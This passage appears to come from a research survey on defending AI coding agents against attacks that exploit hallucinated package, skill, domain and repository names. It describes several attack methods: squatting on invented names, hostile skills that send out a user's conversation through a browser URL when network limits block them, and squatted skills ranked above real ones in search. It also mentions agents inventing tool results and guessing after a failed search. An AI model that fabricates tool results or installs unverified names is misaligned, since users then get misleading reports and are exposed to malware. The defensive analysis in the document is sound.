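Yuan and colleagues also tested verification on its own, by asking seven models whether particular skills existed. On names that the same model had produced, the models had a balanced accuracy of 51%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of real names a model accepts and the share of invented names it rejects. A model that always answered "no" would score 50%, and these models came close to that behaviour, rejecting about 91% of the invented names but accepting only 10% of the real ones. They did little better on names that other models had invented, with a balanced accuracy of 53%.

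This is unsurprising, because the models had to judge from memory and most had learned little or nothing about skills in training. They might do better with well-known software packages, which this test did not cover.

Another option is to accept a name only if several models suggest it. In the skill study, requiring two configurations to agree would have removed 92.8% of the distinct invented names but kept only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three would have removed over 98% of the invented names and kept 21.9% of the real ones. The 92.8% overstates the benefit because it counts rare and common inventions equally. Names that at least two configurations invented made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations, so requiring two to agree would have stopped about 85% of invented recommendations. Some configurations also ran the same model, so their votes were not independent.

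Voting is weakest against the names most useful to an attacker. A vote based only on which models produced a name would approve every package name that all five of Churilov's models invented.

### Checking the registry and the package's history

A registry lookup reliably identifies package names that nobody has registered, but installing those would fail anyway. Once an attacker has registered a name, both the lookup and the installation succeed, so the check misses the attack. It is still worth doing, because removing an unregistered name from a project prevents an attacker from exploiting it there by registering it later.

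Two detectors from 2026 try to close this gap by using more evidence about packages that do exist. In August, Raj and Sahu combined an existence check with a classifier that uses ten features of the package. Eight describe the package's name, including its length and its similarity to the names of popular packages. The other two are the number of maintainers in the package's PyPI record and whether the record links to GitHub. The detector doesn't use the package's age.

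The two features from the PyPI record supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. A simple rule that flagged packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did at least as well. Both scored nearly perfectly, but the test sets contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names per model.

An attacker can easily add a GitHub link to a squatted package. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that realistic details might fool the detector, but they did not test this. The detector also flags legitimate packages, because new ones can look suspicious for months. Many of the flags on registered names in their test were probably false alarms.

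The complete system retries flagged answers and then passes the request to a larger model. It eventually produced code that the detector accepted for 228 of 300 prompts (76%), and could only warn the user in the other 72 cases. Because the 76% counts all code that the detector accepted, it would include code with a squatted package that the detector missed.

The detector from June, described in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), does use a package's age. It gives each warning a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets 98%. A package registered in the past 180 days gets 40% if it has had only one release, 30% if its author field is empty, and 25% if its summary is missing or a single word. If several of these rules apply, the detector uses the highest figure.

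The 98% rests on the reliability of PyPI's answers, while the other three figures are the researchers' own estimates. The detector can revise them with Bayesian updating. It stores each estimate as two numbers, *a* and *b*, and reports the probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A confirmed hit adds one to *a*, and a false alarm adds one to *b*. The rule about empty author fields starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, which gives 30%. One false alarm lowers this to 3/11, or 27%, and twenty lower it to 3/30, or 10%. (The paper gives 13% for twenty, but its formula gives 10%.)

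The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. They counted a name as hallucinated only if PyPI didn't have it, after allowing for packages whose import name differs from their PyPI name.

| Version | Share of flags that were correct | Share of hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|
| Registry check only | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Registry check plus package history | 91.5% | 88.1% |

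The test could not have shown that adding package history improves the detector. It counted any registered package as real, so every additional flag counted as an error and the detector appeared to get worse. The ten additional flags concerned just two packages. Hillah and colleagues did not establish whether either was malicious, and both may be ordinary young projects. The models had not invented the two names, since the prompts had asked for the packages by name.

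All ten flags had a probability of 30%, so a company that blocked only packages above 50% would have let both packages through. One that reviewed everything above 20% would have had two to check, and review is a reasonable use for such a weak signal. An attacker could avoid being flagged by filling in the author field or waiting until the package is more than 180 days old.

The same study suggests that false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. The models invented no packages in 1,134 pieces of code for realistic tasks. All the hallucinations came from 600 pieces written in response to prompts about niche or made-up libraries.

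### Searching before fetching

The largest measured difference in coding agents depends on whether the agent searches the web before it downloads a repository. Spira and colleagues examined 1,381 addresses that Cursor CLI gave for five recent projects, using three models and several wordings of the request:

| Did the agent search? | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
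| No | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent chose when to search, and its choice depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually skipped the search when told to "clone" a project, while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always searched. The two rows therefore compare different mixtures of models and requests, which could explain some of the gap.

Search is still the most likely cause of most of the gap. Models without any tools had nearly always given the wrong owner for recent projects, so a high error rate without search is expected. Gemini CLI showed the same pattern. It searched in only about 15% of runs, and about 88% of the addresses it gave in those runs were right, compared with none in the runs without a search. Searching could hardly have improved the results for famous old projects, because the models already knew them.

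Search did not solve the problem for one of the five projects, which shares its name with other software. When told to clone it, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55% of runs. When the request was a question, all three models were wrong in about half of runs. Users can avoid this error by giving the full address.

Spira and colleagues propose that developers build the search into the download tool, so that an agent can't fetch anything without searching first. They didn't test this. Their search comparison also doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to appear in the results, because they had no squatted copies online at the time. This is a concern because ClawHub's own search ranked some of the researchers' squatted skills above the real ones.

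A forced search also takes time and sometimes fails. When it fails, the agent should stop and tell the user, because the model may otherwise guess, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it was asked for companies' domains and its search timed out.

### What registries can block

A registry can protect all its users, including those whose agents have no safeguards. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats names as the same if they differ only in capital letters or punctuation. These rules blocked more than half of the Python names on Churilov's original list.

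On npm, reserved prefixes protected a few of the listed names, but most could still be registered. The placeholders npm leaves for malicious packages it has removed also help, because models still suggest some of those names.

Registries could reserve the names that models invent most often. If PyPI and npm blocked all 104 of Churilov's shared names, the block would cover 42% of the invented mentions in his study. The real share would probably be lower, because he found the names and counted the mentions in the same responses. The other 58% of mentions are spread over more than 2,000 names. Yuan and colleagues found a similar spread among invented skills and concluded that reserving names can't replace looking up the exact skill.

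Reserving a name also prevents legitimate projects from using it. The registry would have to update its list of reserved names regularly as models change, and either keep the list private or block the names before publishing it.

Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms register the names that models are likely to invent and redirect visitors to the real project. This suits cases where a model names the wrong owner for a repository, because the intended project is clear. An invented package, however, often has no real counterpart to redirect people to.

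The researchers also propose that GitHub stop people from reusing a repository name under a different owner. That would prevent the attack on repositories, but it would also block many legitimate ones, because unrelated projects often share a name and developers routinely keep their own copy of a project under its original name.

ClawHub told the researchers in May 2026 that it was considering reserving high-risk names and checking new skills for names close to existing ones. The second measure would catch a skill whose name is an existing name with one word missing, but it would catch few of the names that models invent from scratch. Only 9.3% of the invented names that Yuan and colleagues collected were close enough to a real skill's name for an ordinary misspelling filter to catch.

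### Watching for predicted names

Defenders can also list the names that models invent and watch for someone to register one. Unit 42 did this with web domains. When someone registers a domain on its watchlist, its system checks the owner and the content, then either blocks the domain or removes it from the list.

Unit 42 reports 18 to 51 days of warning between a model first producing a domain and someone registering it. Its individual cases fit this range except for the Emirati bank, where the attacker registered the domain before a model produced it.

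With a warning of this kind, defenders can inspect a listed domain as soon as someone registers it, instead of waiting for victims to report the site. They still can't predict which of the many listed domains an attacker will choose. Unit 42 detected the fake postal app's domain within hours of its registration, but it doesn't report how many harmless registrations it had to check to find the malicious ones.

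A company could use the warning to register the domains itself. Unit 42's conflicting totals work out at roughly 100 to 270 unregistered domains per brand. At an assumed $10 each, these would cost $1,000 to $2,700 a year, which a bank could easily afford. But different prompts or newer models would produce other domains, so the company could never be sure it had them all.

### Waiting periods and approved lists

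Under a waiting period, an installer refuses any package less than, say, two weeks old. This gives scanners and researchers time to find malware before it reaches anyone. The same rule can apply to web domains and repository owners. It would work best against attackers who move fast, such as those who put malicious content on their domains within hours.

A patient attacker can outlast any waiting period. Name squatters have to wait for victims anyway, and the campaign against the Emirati bank ran for nearly a year. A waiting period also delays security fixes unless the company exempts them, and it blocks new projects, which people often ask agents to download.

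An approved list is stricter than a check that the package exists. The installer accepts only packages that somebody in the company has reviewed, so an attacker who registers an invented name gains nothing unless a reviewer approves the package. The protection depends on the quality of the review, and a hurried reviewer could approve a squatted package with convincing documentation.

Reviewing packages takes staff time, and developers have to wait for each new one. The list also has to cover every way an agent can install software. If the agent can download a repository from the command line, a rule about packages won't stop it. None of these studies tested either defence, although both follow directly from how the attack works.

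### Limiting what the attacker's code can reach

If every earlier defence fails, the agent's permissions determine how much harm the attacker can do. Isolated execution keeps the agent in a container or on a separate computer. Least privilege gives it only the files, passwords and network connections its task requires. For example, if the agent's computer holds no access keys, a script that searches for them finds nothing.

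Spira and colleagues' tests of hostile skills included two assistants with such limits. ZeroClaw, which restricts the commands that can contact the internet, blocked the program that the skill used to send out the user's messages. The attack still succeeded, because the assistant then opened the attacker's address in the user's browser with the conversation and stored memories in the URL. A limit on network connections therefore has to cover every program the agent can start.

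NanoClaw's developers say its container kept the attack away from the user's other files, but not from anything the agent could read. OpenClaw's developers treat any skill the user has installed as trusted, so they closed the researchers' report as outside their security policy. The critical decision for OpenClaw users is therefore whether to install a skill.

Tight limits make an agent less useful. An agent without network access can't download a project, and one without access keys can't publish the finished program. Users can grant each permission when a task needs it, but this interrupts the work they wanted to hand over.

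Human approval has the same drawback. Spira and colleagues consider it increasingly impractical as agents become more independent. Neither team ran a controlled study, which Yuan and colleagues say would be needed to learn whether real users install invented skills. An approval prompt would give people more to judge by than the name alone if it showed the owner, the account's age and whether the user or the model had supplied the name.

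### Signed receipts for tool calls

Receipts protect against invented tool results. The integration layer records the tool, inputs and result of each call it carries out, and signs this receipt with a secret key withheld from the model. Other software can then compare the agent's report with the receipts. If the report includes a file scan that has no receipt, the software can reject the report.

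A receipt proves only that a call took place and what it returned. It doesn't show that the agent chose the right tool, gave it the right inputs or got a complete result. The agent that added up half a sales table would have had a valid receipt for its data. A download from an attacker's repository would also have a valid receipt, because the integration layer did fetch it. The receipt would at least record the exact address, which investigators could compare with the user's request to see whether the model had supplied the repository owner's name.
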